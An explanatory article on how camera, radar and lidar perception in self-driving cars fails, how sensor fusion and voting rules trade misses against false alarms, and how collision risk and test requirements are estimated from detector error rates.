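# The safety of multi-sensor and single-sensor learned perception in autonomous vehicles

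## What do cameras, radar and lidar measure, and when has learned perception failed?

In a self-driving vehicle, perception turns sensor readings into a description of what is nearby, where it is and how it moves. A planning system uses this description to choose a manoeuvre, and a control system then steers and brakes. Current vehicles do most of this perception with neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from labelled examples. Some manufacturers use only cameras, while others add radar, which measures distance with radio waves, and lidar, which measures it with laser light. Engineers disagree about how much safety a second or third kind of sensing, or modality, adds. Much of the disagreement concerns how the sensors and networks fail.

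### What each sensor measures

A camera is a passive sensor that relies on light from sources such as the sun, street lamps or headlights, and records brightness and colour at each pixel. The image shows outlines and texture in detail, and vehicles rely on cameras to read signs and the colour of traffic lights. The image does not record distance. All points along one line of sight land on the same pixel, so a small object nearby and a large one far away can look the same. Software has to estimate depth, either from cues such as apparent size or from how far an object shifts between the images from two side-by-side cameras. If the cameras are B metres apart and have a focal length of f pixels, an object that shifts by s pixels is fB/s metres away. With f = 2,000 and B = 0.3, a pedestrian at 40 metres shifts by 15 pixels, and an error of one pixel changes the estimate by about 2.7 metres. At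 80 metres, the same error changes it by about 11 metres. A single image does not measure speed directly either. Software calculates speed from successive positions, so errors in depth also cause errors in speed.

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Light takes about 267 billionths of a second to reach an object 40 metres away and return. Sweeping the beam across the scene produces a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional positions, each with the strength of its echo. Lidar measures distance accurately and captures shape well at close range. It does not record colour, and most lidars do not measure speed, though some designs obtain it from a change in the light's frequency. The points also thin out with distance. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, about forty strike a pedestrian at 40 metres and about three at 150 metres. The review *Sensing and Machine Learning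 for Automotive Perception* (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) names this low density as a major constraint and describes lidar networks that detect mainly vehicles and no pedestrians.

Radar uses radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz. It measures distance from the echo and speed from the Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by motion towards or away from the antenna. Of the three sensors, only radar routinely measures speed directly, but it measures only the motion along the line of sight. A pedestrian walking straight across the road ahead has almost no such motion of her own, so her echo shifts by about as much as the echoes of the parked cars beside her.

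Radar measures fine shape poorly. The angular width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. A wavelength of 4 millimetres and an antenna of 10 centimetres give a beam 4 metres across at a distance of 100 metres, about the width of a traffic lane. Pandharipande and colleagues note that in nuScenes, a large public collection of driving data, a vehicle often produces fewer than ten radar points. Older automotive radars also don't measure height, so they have difficulty distinguishing a bridge overhead from an obstacle on the road. So-called 4D radars measure height as well as distance, direction and speed. Peng, Tang and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey of these systems, *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments*, that the data are still sparse and noisy enough that radar alone often gives unsatisfactory results.

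Weather, dirt and awkward surfaces affect cameras, radar and lidar to very different degrees. The table combines accounts from *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) and from Pandharipande and colleagues.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Too little light, more noise | Little effect | No effect |
| Glare, low sun, tunnel exits | Loss of detail | Little effect | No effect |
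| Fog | Loss of contrast | Scattered light, shorter range, fewer points | Little effect |
| Rain and snow | Drops on the lens, blur | Fewer true points, false points from snowflakes | Little effect in the air; water on the cover weakens the signal |
| Dirt or ice on the sensor | Blocked view | Blocked beams | Weakened signal |
| Difficult surfaces | Glare from shiny surfaces | Missing echoes from absorbing or wet surfaces | Ghost objects from repeated reflections |
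| Other vehicles' sensors | None | Stray points | Interference |

Findings that radar performs well in bad weather need careful interpretation. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera (2026)*, a simulation study, cites negligible effects of fog and rain on radar and moderate to severe effects on lidar and cameras. Its simulation degrades the camera and lidar data but leaves the radar data unchanged, because no validated model of radar degradation exists. A fused system's good performance in that kind of simulated fog therefore depends on the assumption that fog does not affect radar. The real-world recordings that the study cites do support stable radar detection in fog and rain, but a simulation of clean sensors leaves out the separate problem of water or dirt on the radar's cover.

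### From measurements to boxes

Developers train a detector on recordings in which people, or slow and careful offline software, have drawn a box around every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. An algorithm compares the network's output with these labels and repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. YOLO, a family of camera detectors, divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes for all cells in one pass. Two-stage detectors such as R-CNN first propose regions that may hold an object and then classify each region. Some lidar networks process the points directly, while others first arrange them into an image.

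Every design outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Some networks also compute each object's speed from several frames or from radar. Otherwise, a tracking program links the boxes from frame to frame and calculates the speed. Ordinary training does not guarantee that the confidence score is an accurate probability, so more or fewer than 80 percent of the objects scored 0.8 may really be there.

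The vehicle cannot brake for every low-scoring box, so developers set a threshold and discard the boxes that score below it. A miss, or false negative, is an obstacle that matters but isn't reported in time. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of an obstacle that isn't there. Raising the threshold leads to more misses and fewer false alarms.

Classical radar processing shows the trade in a form that one can calculate. The radar divides its data into cells of distance and speed, compares the power in each cell with a threshold, and declares an object where the power is higher. Suppose that noise and echo both fluctuate in the standard textbook way (with amplitudes that follow the Rayleigh distribution), and that the echo is on average S times as strong as the noise. If F is the probability of a false alarm in an empty cell, the probability of detecting a real object in a single look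 is

D = F^(1/(1+S)).

For S = 100 and F = one in a million, D is about 0.87, so the radar misses about 13 percent of targets. Raising F to one in ten thousand cuts misses to about 9 percent, but a radar with 100,000 cells per sweep then averages ten false alarms per sweep instead of one every ten sweeps. Only a stronger echo or another source of information can reduce both misses and false alarms at once. In practice, the radar estimates the noise from neighbouring cells and adjusts its threshold to hold F constant, a method called constant false alarm rate detection.

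A neural network's confidence follows no such formula. Developers measure both error rates on labelled recordings, plot them as a curve and use it to choose a threshold. The curve holds only for conditions like those in the recordings.

How dangerous false alarms are compared with misses is debatable. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a paper from the chipmaker Intel, treats misses as the main concern and false alarms as a matter of comfort, as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. But Weast also observes that human drivers often follow too closely, and such a driver may well hit an automated car that brakes hard for no reason. Misses are still more serious in most cases, since the car can run over a pedestrian, but a design that eliminates them by braking too readily replaces some of that risk with a risk of rear-end collisions.

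### Three places to combine sensors

A vehicle with several types of sensor must combine their data at some stage between the raw measurements and the final output. For example, a pedestrian in a dark coat might step onto an unlit road 40 metres ahead in light rain. The camera image would show a faint outline, the lidar would return a column of about forty points, and the radar would return a weak echo that gives the distance correctly but the direction only roughly.

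In raw-data fusion, or early fusion, software first aligns the measurements by projecting the forty lidar points onto the image, which gives the faint pixels a distance. A single network then processes pixels and points together. No measurements have been discarded at this stage, and the network can use the outline and the distance jointly. The alignment must be precise, however. If the lidar has turned by one degree relative to the camera, the points land 0.7 metres to one side at the pedestrian's distance, which is enough to put them on the road beside the pedestrian.

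In feature-level fusion, a separate first part of the network converts each sensor's data into features, which are arrays of numbers that respond to patterns such as a vertical edge or an upright cluster of points. A shared part of the network then merges the features before detecting anything. For this pedestrian, the weak response to the outline, the stronger response to the column of points and the slight response to the echo can together produce one high-confidence box, even where no single sensor would have justified one. Pandharipande and colleagues use the term mid-level fusion more loosely to include designs that look up radar detections to refine a preliminary camera result.

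In late fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, and a rule combines the results. Suppose the detectors give a pedestrian confidence scores of 0.35 from the camera, 0.6 from the lidar and 0.45 from the radar. With a threshold of 0.5 for each, only the lidar detects her, so the vehicle brakes if the rule requires one detection but drives on if it requires two. With thresholds of 0.4, the radar detects her as well, and the vehicle brakes under either rule. Late fusion can also combine the scores before applying any threshold, which preserves the difference between a score of 0.45 and one of 0.02.

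A channel here means a sensor or group of sensors whose data is processed separately to determine whether an obstacle is present. The late-fusion vehicle therefore has three channels, while the vehicle with raw-data or feature-level fusion has one, however many sensors it carries. Weast's case against merging everything centres on this difference. A network built to rely on all three sensor types may fail when mud covers the front camera, but a vehicle with one complete camera channel and one complete radar-and-lidar channel can still use the latter. However, feature-level fusion can use evidence that separate detectors would have discarded, as the dark coat example shows.

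Many current fusion networks merge features on a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the surroundings seen from above. A grid of 100 by 100 metres with half-metre cells has 40,000 cells, each storing a list of features. Lidar and radar data are easy to place on the grid because they include distances. Camera features have only a direction, so the network must first estimate their depth or spread them along the line of sight. If the depth estimate for our pedestrian, 40 metres away, is off by 10 percent, her camera outline lands 4 metres, or eight cells, from her lidar points, and the network has two weak pieces of evidence in different places. When the camera features are placed correctly, the shared grid makes it simple to add or compare sensor types. Pandharipande and colleagues cite a camera-lidar network of this type that outperformed both single sensors and an earlier camera-radar design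 in bad weather and poor light. Some later designs also weight the sensors. Peng and colleagues describe 3D-LRF, which merges lidar and radar and uses weather-sensitive camera features to regulate how much information passes through.

### When a miss counts

Detectors process many frames a second, and they drop objects for a frame or two all the time. Weast asks whether an object that a sensor identifies in 59 of 60 frames should count as a failure, and answers that a sensing error matters only if it could lead to a crash. The distance needed to stop gives this a definite meaning. A car at speed v that takes t seconds to react and then slows at a rate a needs

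vt + v²/(2a)

metres. At 50 kilometres an hour, with half a second to react and braking of 6 metres per second squared, that is 23 metres. The pedestrian at 40 metres leaves 17 metres to spare, or about 1.2 seconds. If the detector misses her for 0.3 seconds and then reports her, the car stops in time. If it first reports her at 20 metres, the car hits her at reduced speed unless it can steer away, and a perfect record from then on changes nothing. At 100 kilometres an hour the stopping distance is 78 metres, and the same first report at 40 metres comes too late.

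The natural unit for counting misses is therefore the encounter, an occasion when the vehicle must decide whether to respond to something in its path. An encounter may span dozens of frames, and it contains a miss if the perception system has not adequately reported the object by the last moment when braking could prevent a collision. Numerical targets for driving safety are much easier to apply to encounters than to frames.

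Standard accuracy scores average over all labelled objects, so a distant pedestrian counts as much as one directly in front of the car. They also reward overlap between the predicted and true boxes. Pandharipande and colleagues describe a case where the box with the higher overlap leaves part of the object uncovered, while a lower-scoring box covers all of it. If the planner treats everything outside the box as free space, the lower-scoring box is safer. The planner's driving style matters too, because a slower car can operate safely with a shorter detection range.

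### A broken sensor and a misread scene

Perception can miss an object because hardware malfunctions, as when a camera's pixels fail, a lidar's laser loses power, or an impact knocks a radar out of alignment. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers these malfunctions and ordinary software errors. Perception can also miss an object when every component works to specification. For example, a camera may take a sharp picture of a person in an unusual costume, but the network doesn't draw a box around them. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards from such performance limits, whether they are in the network or in a working sensor that loses contrast in fog. Possenti and colleagues also call fog a "fault" for convenience, but note that the strict ISO definition is narrower.

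Sensor failures and misread scenes need different defences. Missing data or a failed self-test often reveals a dead sensor, and a spare can take over. A misread scene may trigger no alarm, because the data are normal and so is a report of an empty road. A second camera of the same type, feeding the same network, may well repeat the mistake. Some problems fall between these cases. A sensor's alignment can drift slowly, or several causes can combine, as when salt and damp corrode a seal and moisture then gets into the sensor. Fusion can hide a sensor's decline because the other sensors mask its errors, so Possenti and colleagues call for separate diagnostic systems that identify which sensor has gone wrong.

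### Two current sensor sets

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses cameras, radar and lidar. In February 2026 it announced the start of driverless operation with its sixth-generation system, which has 17-megapixel cameras, short-range lidars that add distances to the camera images, imaging radar, and microphones for sirens (Waymo, 2026). Waymo (2024) had listed 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for this generation. Electrek, a trade news site, repeated those numbers in its report on the launch and said the previous generation had 29 cameras and 5 lidars. Waymo says that lidar and radar provide redundancy when something limits a camera's view, and that cleaning systems keep the lenses clear.

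Tesla relies on cameras to sense the outside world. Tesla's *Cameras*, a page of the Chinese edition of the Model Y manual, lists eight exterior cameras: one above the front grille, one above the rear number plate, two at the top of the windscreen, one in each door pillar and one on each front fender. The companion page, Tesla's *About Self-Driving*, states that the self-driving features use these cameras and that the driver must stay attentive. The Cybercab, a two-seat taxi that Tesla put into service in Austin in September 2026, has no driver, steering wheel or pedals. According to BGR's *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)* (2026), it has eight exterior cameras in the same arrangement and no lidar. Its radar is inside the cabin, where it detects who is sitting in the seats and controls the airbags.

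## How is the safety of single-sensor learned perception analysed?

Safety targets for a vehicle limit its collisions or injuries per hour or per kilometre, while tests of a detector count correct and incorrect boxes. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with two claims from an earlier proposal for a safety case. One claim is that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other is that a YOLOv3 detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of the images that contain them. The proposal did not explain how the detector's performance affects the crash rate. To find out, an analyst has to trace how detection errors affect the rest of the vehicle and whether they lead to a collision.

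### From a missed frame to a collision

Let E be the number of encounters per hour, q the probability that a miss lasts until braking can no longer prevent a collision, and c the probability that nothing else prevents it, such as steering or a pedestrian jumping aside. The expected number of collisions per hour is then

E × q × c.

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of emergency braking. A car drives at constant speed along a single-lane road where stationary objects sometimes block the way, and it brakes fully when it estimates that an object is closer than a set distance. If there is less than one object per 100 kilometres and the car detects fewer than one in 1,000 of them too late, it has less than one collision per 100,000 kilometres.

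At 50 kilometres an hour, these limits mean one object every two hours and one collision every 2,000 hours. The car in this example can't steer around anything, so c is 1. If steering prevented nine in ten collisions, there would be one every 20,000 hours. To have only one collision in ten million hours on the same road, even with this steering, the car would have to detect all but one in 500,000 objects in time.

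The value of q depends on how misses are correlated across frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive missed frames, and five more missed frames lead to a crash. If the detector misses 10 percent of frames overall, the probability of missing a given run of fourteen frames is one in 100 trillion when misses are independent, but one in ten when the detector misses either every frame of an approach or none.

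Real detectors fall between these extremes, and consecutive frames are so similar that errors tend to repeat. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore assume the worst possible dependence when they argue that a car is safe. In that case, q can be as high as the miss probability of the best single frame, and the other frames don't help. When they argue that a car is unsafe, they assume independence, which favours the car. Between the two bounds, the data are not enough to decide whether the car is safe.

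Even a short gap in detection can be dangerous if the controller handles it badly. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports highway tests in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average, a delay in which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 17 metres. The cars collided in 27.3 percent of runs. With the same detector, a controller that kept the vehicle in memory might have avoided some of these collisions, so q depends on the detector, tracker and controller together.

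Salay and colleagues extend the calculation to situations other than braking. They pair each sensitive situation with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it, and call the pair a hazardous misperception pattern. For example, a car waiting to turn left may fail to detect an oncoming vehicle for several frames and start its turn. The analyst estimates how often each situation occurs and how often the dangerous sequence occurs within it, multiplies the two, and adds the products. Salay and colleagues also treat conditions that affect perception, such as fog, separately. Suppose q is one in 100,000 in clear weather and one in 1,000 in fog, and 5 percent of encounters happen in fog. Fog then accounts for 84 percent of the late detections.

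The value of c can determine whether perception matters much. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) finds that accident risk comes mainly from failures of the driving policy (the planning software). In one of its experiments, the policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing after a perception failure and a 1 in a million chance after a correct detection. Perception failures then add more risk than ordinary policy failures only if perception misses more than about 1 in 1,000 hazards. If the policy failed after 1 in 10 perception failures, the threshold would be 1 in 100,000. The modellers assumed the experiment's probabilities rather than measuring them, so the result is weak evidence of how a particular car behaves after a miss.

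### Error rates and exposure

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, include false alarms as well as misses. They multiply the rate of each error by the share of driving time in which that error would cause a collision:

collision rate = (miss rate × exposure to misses) + (false alarm rate × exposure to false alarms).

An emergency braking system might miss the vehicle ahead once in 10,000 hours and brake hard for nothing once in 1,000 hours. If 20 percent of misses happen when the car is close enough to a braking or slower vehicle to hit it, and 1 percent of false alarms happen when the driver behind is too close to react, misses cause 2 collisions per 100,000 hours and false alarms cause 1. The total is one collision in about 33,000 hours. Lowering the detection threshold to halve the misses would reduce this total only if false alarms less than doubled. This counts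 all collisions equally, so an engineer who considers hitting a stopped truck worse than a low-speed rear-end collision would accept more false alarms.

To estimate exposure, Oboril and colleagues used drone recordings of traffic on German highways. They counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car was on course to hit it in less than five seconds. Such situations made up 30.8 percent of driving time at 80 to 100 kilometres an hour, 17.6 percent at 100 to 130 and 11.5 percent at 130 to 180. The average, weighted by the time spent at each speed, is 19.9 percent, so about one in five serious misses would lead to a collision. They left out false alarms because at 130 kilometres an hour, a one-second false alarm causes a severe collision only if the driver behind is less than 20 metres away.

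The model assumes that perception errors and dangerous situations are independent. Spray from a truck ahead could easily violate this assumption, because it blocks the camera's view exactly when the car is close behind another vehicle. If misses were three times as common in dangerous situations as on average, the collision rate would be three times the model's estimate. The exposure figures are also based on human drivers, and Oboril and colleagues point out that an automated car may get into more or fewer dangerous situations.

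### How safe is safe enough?

Oboril and colleagues start from the 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries on German highways in 2019, over 252.8 billion kilometres driven. At an average of 100 kilometres an hour, that is one accident in about 130,000 hours. They consider it a good target to be 10 to 100 times better than a human driver, so they aim for one such collision in one to ten million hours. With an exposure of 19.9 percent, the detector may have at most one serious miss in 200,000 to two million hours.

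Targets based on deaths are stricter. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, use the 2019 rate for all German roads, which was 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres, or one per 250 million kilometres. At 50 to 100 kilometres an hour, that is one death every 2.5 to 5 million hours, and a machine required to be safer than people would need a lower rate. Aviation engineers commonly limit each catastrophic failure condition to one occurrence per billion flight hours, and some writers on automated driving use the same figure.

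Perception can account for only part of the acceptable risk, since planning, brakes and other parts of the car also fail. Gottschalk and colleagues give it between a tenth and a half, and call for more research on the right share. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) offers a rough comparison from four planners that use a trained network all the way from sensor data to the planned path. Collisions with undetected objects made up 10.6 to 20.7 percent of the total, and collisions with detected objects made up 71 to 85 percent. These research planners have many faults, and the share due to missed objects would rise if their planning improved and their detection did not.

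### The cost of proof by testing

The most direct way to show that a car meets a target is to drive it until the record is long enough. Suppose the probability of a failure in any hour is p and the hours are independent. The probability of N hours without a failure is (1 − p)^N, which is very close to e^(−pN) when p is small. To claim with confidence 1 − α that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a car with failure rate p would complete it with probability α at most. This gives

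N ≥ −ln(α)/p.

For 95 percent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3. Demonstrating a rate of at most one failure in ten million hours therefore takes about 30 million hours without a failure, and demonstrating one in a billion hours takes about three billion. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would take about four months to reach 30 million hours and 34 years to reach three billion.

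These are minimum figures. If one failure occurs, the required distance or time rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p. A car that just meets the target has a 95 percent chance of failing the zero-failure test. To have an 80 percent chance of passing, its failure rate would have to be about 13 times lower than the target. Vaicenavicius and colleagues also note that a change to most parts of the driving system means, in principle, restarting the test from zero. Developers who update their networks every few weeks therefore could not complete a 34-year test.

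Gottschalk and colleagues apply the formula to perception and convert the distance into labelled camera frames. Their result ranges from 1.5 trillion to 23,000 trillion frames, depending on five assumptions.

| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven per fatal accident, human drivers | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km | 10 times |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m | 10 times |
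| Statistical factor, −ln(α) | 3.0 (95% confidence) | 9.2 (99.99% confidence) | 3 times |
| Required improvement on human drivers | 10 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| Share of acceptable risk for perception | 1/2 | 1/10 | 5 times |
| **Labelled frames needed** | **1.5 trillion** | **23,000 trillion** | **15,000 times** |

The choice of confidence level accounts for only a factor of three in this range. The rest comes from assumptions that Gottschalk and colleagues call ad hoc. They use one frame every 1 to 10 metres because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. They also raise the distance per fatal accident by a factor of up to ten because many people who die in crashes did not cause them. How much safer the car should be than a human driver is an ethical and political question.

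Human labelling would be too expensive even for the low estimate of 1.5 trillion frames. At five minutes per frame and the German minimum wage, it would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Counting injuries instead of deaths would cut the number of frames roughly a hundredfold, to somewhat over ten billion. Automatic labelling would be cheaper, but label errors would limit how low a miss rate the test could show.

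Gottschalk and colleagues don't allow testers to skip frames that contain no other road users, because fatal crashes with driver-assistance systems have happened in situations that people would not have considered dangerous. A tester who discards the "easy" frames needs additional evidence that none of them is dangerous.

### Why average accuracy says little about risk

Frame accuracy does not distinguish scattered misses from consecutive ones. Suppose two detectors are tested on 1,000 encounters of 50 frames each, and each misses the vehicle in 500 of the 50,000 frames, for an accuracy of 99 percent. The first detector misses single frames in 500 different encounters, and a tracker easily fills these gaps. The second misses all 50 frames in ten encounters, and the car may crash in each of them. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own model, which treats one error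 lasting 500 frames like 100 errors lasting 5 frames each.

Average precision, the usual summary of a detector's accuracy, gives near and distant objects equal weight and does not account for their speed, as *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. The score also averages over the conditions in the test set, so a detector that does badly in fog can score well if the set contains little fog.

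Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead measure each miss by the braking it would require. For a stationary object R metres ahead, a car at speed v with a reaction time t needs a deceleration of

v²/(2(R − vt)).

Kaul and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, so a car at 50 kilometres an hour must brake at 2.7 metres per second squared if it detects the object at 40 metres. At 20 metres it must brake at 6.1, which is emergency braking, and at 14 metres at 9.8, close to the limit of the tyres on a dry road. The score for a miss is the highest deceleration required while the object remains undetected. The score for a false alarm is the average unnecessary braking multiplied by its duration. One phantom object that persisted for 19 seconds accounted for 26 kilometres an hour of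 lost speed, though it never required hard braking in any frame.

Kaul and colleagues found that between 65 and 93 percent of errors on two public datasets fell below the thresholds they set for criticality. Their scores also show differences between detectors that would not be visible in a single accuracy figure. For cars in nuScenes, a lidar-only system had 696 critical misses and 4,816 critical false alarms, while a network that fused lidar and camera had 919 and 454. These counts do not establish that fusion causes misses, because all the detectors used the same confidence threshold of 0.1 even though their confidence scores are calibrated differently. Another threshold could change the ranking.

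The counts of critical misses are also too high, partly because the method doesn't account for where the lanes are. Roughly 90 percent of the critical misses of cars in nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path. An object also counts as missed if the detector places it 2.1 metres from its true position. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find cases that deserve a closer look, but say they are not suitable for safety certification.

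A simpler test is whether the detector reports an object while the car still has enough distance to stop. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies this test to stop signs, using the combined confidence of five camera detectors. At 30 miles an hour with a reaction time of one second, the car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. A detector that first reliably recognises the sign at 40 metres would therefore pass on dry asphalt but fail on wet. Fog and a low sun reduced performance most. Most of the data come from a simulator, and recordings from a test car provide only a qualitative check.

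### Risk-weighted training and models of the braking loop

Ordinary training penalises a perception error by how wrong the output is, regardless of what then happens to the vehicle. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) add a second penalty for the danger the error creates. To set this penalty, they simulate the whole system and calculate the expected harm from each possible error in each state. They also generate more training images of states where detection makes a large difference, mostly those with just enough time to avoid a collision. States where a collision is already unavoidable get little weight, because detecting the object no longer helps.

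Corso and colleagues tested the method on aircraft, using a neural network that detects other planes in camera images. In 1,000 simulated encounters that would all have ended in a near mid-air collision without evasive action, training with the additional images reduced near collisions by 33 percent compared with ordinary training, and adding the new penalty increased the reduction to 37 percent. They ignored the risk from false alarms, which is easier to justify in open airspace than on a road with another car close behind, and they stress that the method gives no safety guarantee. For cars, *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) applies a related idea to the position of the bounding box, with a training penalty that gives more weight to the parts of an object that matter most for the vehicle's safety.

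A 37 percent reduction is useful but small next to the factors of 10 to 100 in the safety targets. Better training also doesn't measure q. To estimate it, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, build a statistical model of the detector and connect it to a model of the brakes. They divide the approach to an obstacle into short ranges of distance and estimate the probability of detection in each from labelled images. Each estimate is an interval that covers the sampling error, widened to allow for changes in the probability within the range. A verification program then calculates the lowest and highest probability that the car stops in time.

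Cleaveland and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator with YOLO11, a recent object detector. They collected 181,000 images from drives towards a parked car at a constant 6 metres per second, and used them to predict the outcome of emergency braking from 20 metres per second at a distance of 50 metres. The simulated car crashed in 330 of 500 braking runs (66 percent). Coming within 5 metres of the obstacle counted as a crash, so the car had only 45 metres in which to stop and little room for missed detections. Braking at 6 metres per second squared would take 33 of those metres, leaving 0.6 seconds to detect the obstacle.

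The predicted interval contained the measured crash rate, including its statistical uncertainty, for every width of distance range tested. An earlier method that used single estimates without confidence intervals never did. This is good evidence for including the uncertainty, even though wider distance ranges made the prediction much less precise. However, the images and braking runs came from the same simulator with the same obstacle, so the experiment does not show that a model built from one set of roads would hold on another.

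### The gap between measured error rates and targets

Oboril and colleagues also applied their model to a real detector, PointPillars, a lidar network that finds about 90 percent of objects. In 1.4 hours of recordings, it had three serious misses that lasted 17 frames in total. Counting each frame as a failure gives 12.1 failures per hour, and with the highway exposure the model predicts a severe collision every 0.4 hours. The target is one every one to ten million hours. Counting each miss as one failure instead would lengthen the predicted interval to about 2.3 hours, still far short of the target.

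That estimate is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes every undetected vehicle is stationary and the car is driving at the speed limit. It also combines detector errors from one dataset with exposure from German highways. Oboril and colleagues chose an academic detector to illustrate the method and expect a commercial system to do much better. Even a flawless result on the same recordings would not have shown that a detector was safe. If a detector made no serious misses in those 1.4 hours, the zero-failure formula would give an upper limit of about two per hour at 95 percent confidence. The easier of the two targets requires a limit of one in 200,000 hours, which is about 400,000 times lower.

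Splitting the problem into parts greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate that about 16,000 detection samples and 26,500 kilometres of road observations could show, with 90 percent confidence, that their braking car has less than one collision per million kilometres. This assumes that the true rates of late detections and obstacles are each half of their limits. A direct test would need 2.3 million kilometres without a collision. At 50 kilometres an hour, though, one collision per million kilometres is still one in 20,000 hours. Showing that a system meets the earlier requirement of one late detection in 500,000 objects would take 1.5 million test encounters without a late detection, all representative of the roads where the car will drive. Redundant channels could reduce this number sharply if their failures were independent.

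## Can several sensors be modelled as an ensemble of binary classifiers?

The simplest model of redundant camera, radar and lidar channels treats each channel as a binary classifier, a program that answers yes or no to the question "Is there something in my path that I must brake for?" A voting rule then combines the answers. The model ignores how the sensors work. It suits late fusion but not feature-level fusion, which produces only one answer, so there is nothing to vote on.

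Two numbers describe each channel. The miss rate m is the share of encounters with a real obstacle in which the channel reports nothing. The false alarm rate f is the share of encounters without a real obstacle in which it reports one. An encounter without a real obstacle might involve a plastic bag, a shadow, or a bridge that a radar reports as a stopped truck.

### Voting rules

If the channels are independent, a miss by one channel does not change the probability that another misses the same obstacle. Likewise, when there is no obstacle, a false alarm by one channel does not change the probability of a false alarm by another. Only the errors have to be unrelated, so the outputs of good channels still agree most of the time because they respond to the same obstacles.

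Under the "any channel" rule, the car brakes if at least one channel reports an obstacle. With two channels, it misses an obstacle only if both miss it, but it brakes for nothing if either gives a false alarm. The combined miss rate M and false alarm rate F are

M = m₁ × m₂

F = f₁ + f₂ − f₁ × f₂.

The "all channels" rule swaps the two formulas, so the misses nearly add up and the false alarms multiply. Under "two of three", the car makes an error when exactly two channels err, which can happen in three ways, or when all three do. If every channel has the same miss rate m, this gives

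M = 3m²(1 − m) + m³ = 3m² − 2m³,

and the same formula with f in place of m gives the false alarms.

If each channel has 1 percent misses and 1 percent false alarms, an "any of two" rule has 0.01 percent misses and 1.99 percent false alarms, and a "both of two" rule has the reverse. The two rates still add up to 2 percent, as they do for a single channel, so adding the second channel only exchanges one kind of error for the other. A "two of three" rule has about 0.03 percent of each. This majority rule has lower rates of both errors than a single channel whenever the individual error rates are below 50 percent.

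Two channels can also reduce one error without increasing the other, if developers adjust the detection thresholds to suit the voting rule. By the radar formula given earlier, D = F^(1/(1+S)), a radar whose echo is 100 times as strong as the noise and whose false alarm probability is one in a million misses 12.8 percent of targets. If developers add a second, independent radar under the "any" rule and raise both thresholds to halve each radar's false alarm probability, the pair has the same false alarm probability as the original radar but misses only 1.8 percent of targets. Under the "both" rule, each radar can have a false alarm probability of one in a thousand for the same combined probability, but the pair still misses 12.8 percent, so the second radar brings no gain.

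In general, the best thresholds and the best voting rule depend on each other. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) reports that finding them together is computationally hard and that identical sensors should sometimes have different thresholds.

### Which errors cause crashes?

False alarms can lead to rear-end collisions, and *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, counts them as a safety risk alongside misses. If false alarms were harmless, "any channel" would always be the best rule, and every additional sensor would make the car safer.

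Let s be the share of encounters that involve a real obstacle, a the share of misses that lead to a collision, and b the share of false alarms that do. The expected number of collisions per encounter is then

s × M × a + (1 − s) × F × b.

The table shows collisions per 100,000 encounters for two kinds of road. It uses the values from the earlier emergency braking example, 20 percent for a and 1 percent for b, and channels with a 1 percent rate of each type of error.

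| Voting rule | Misses | False alarms | Collisions if 10% of obstacles are real | Collisions if 1% are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% | 29 | 12 |
| Any of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 18 | 20 |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 40 | 4 |
| Any of three | 0.0001% | 2.97% | 27 | 29 |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| All of three | 2.97% | 0.0001% | 59 | 6 |

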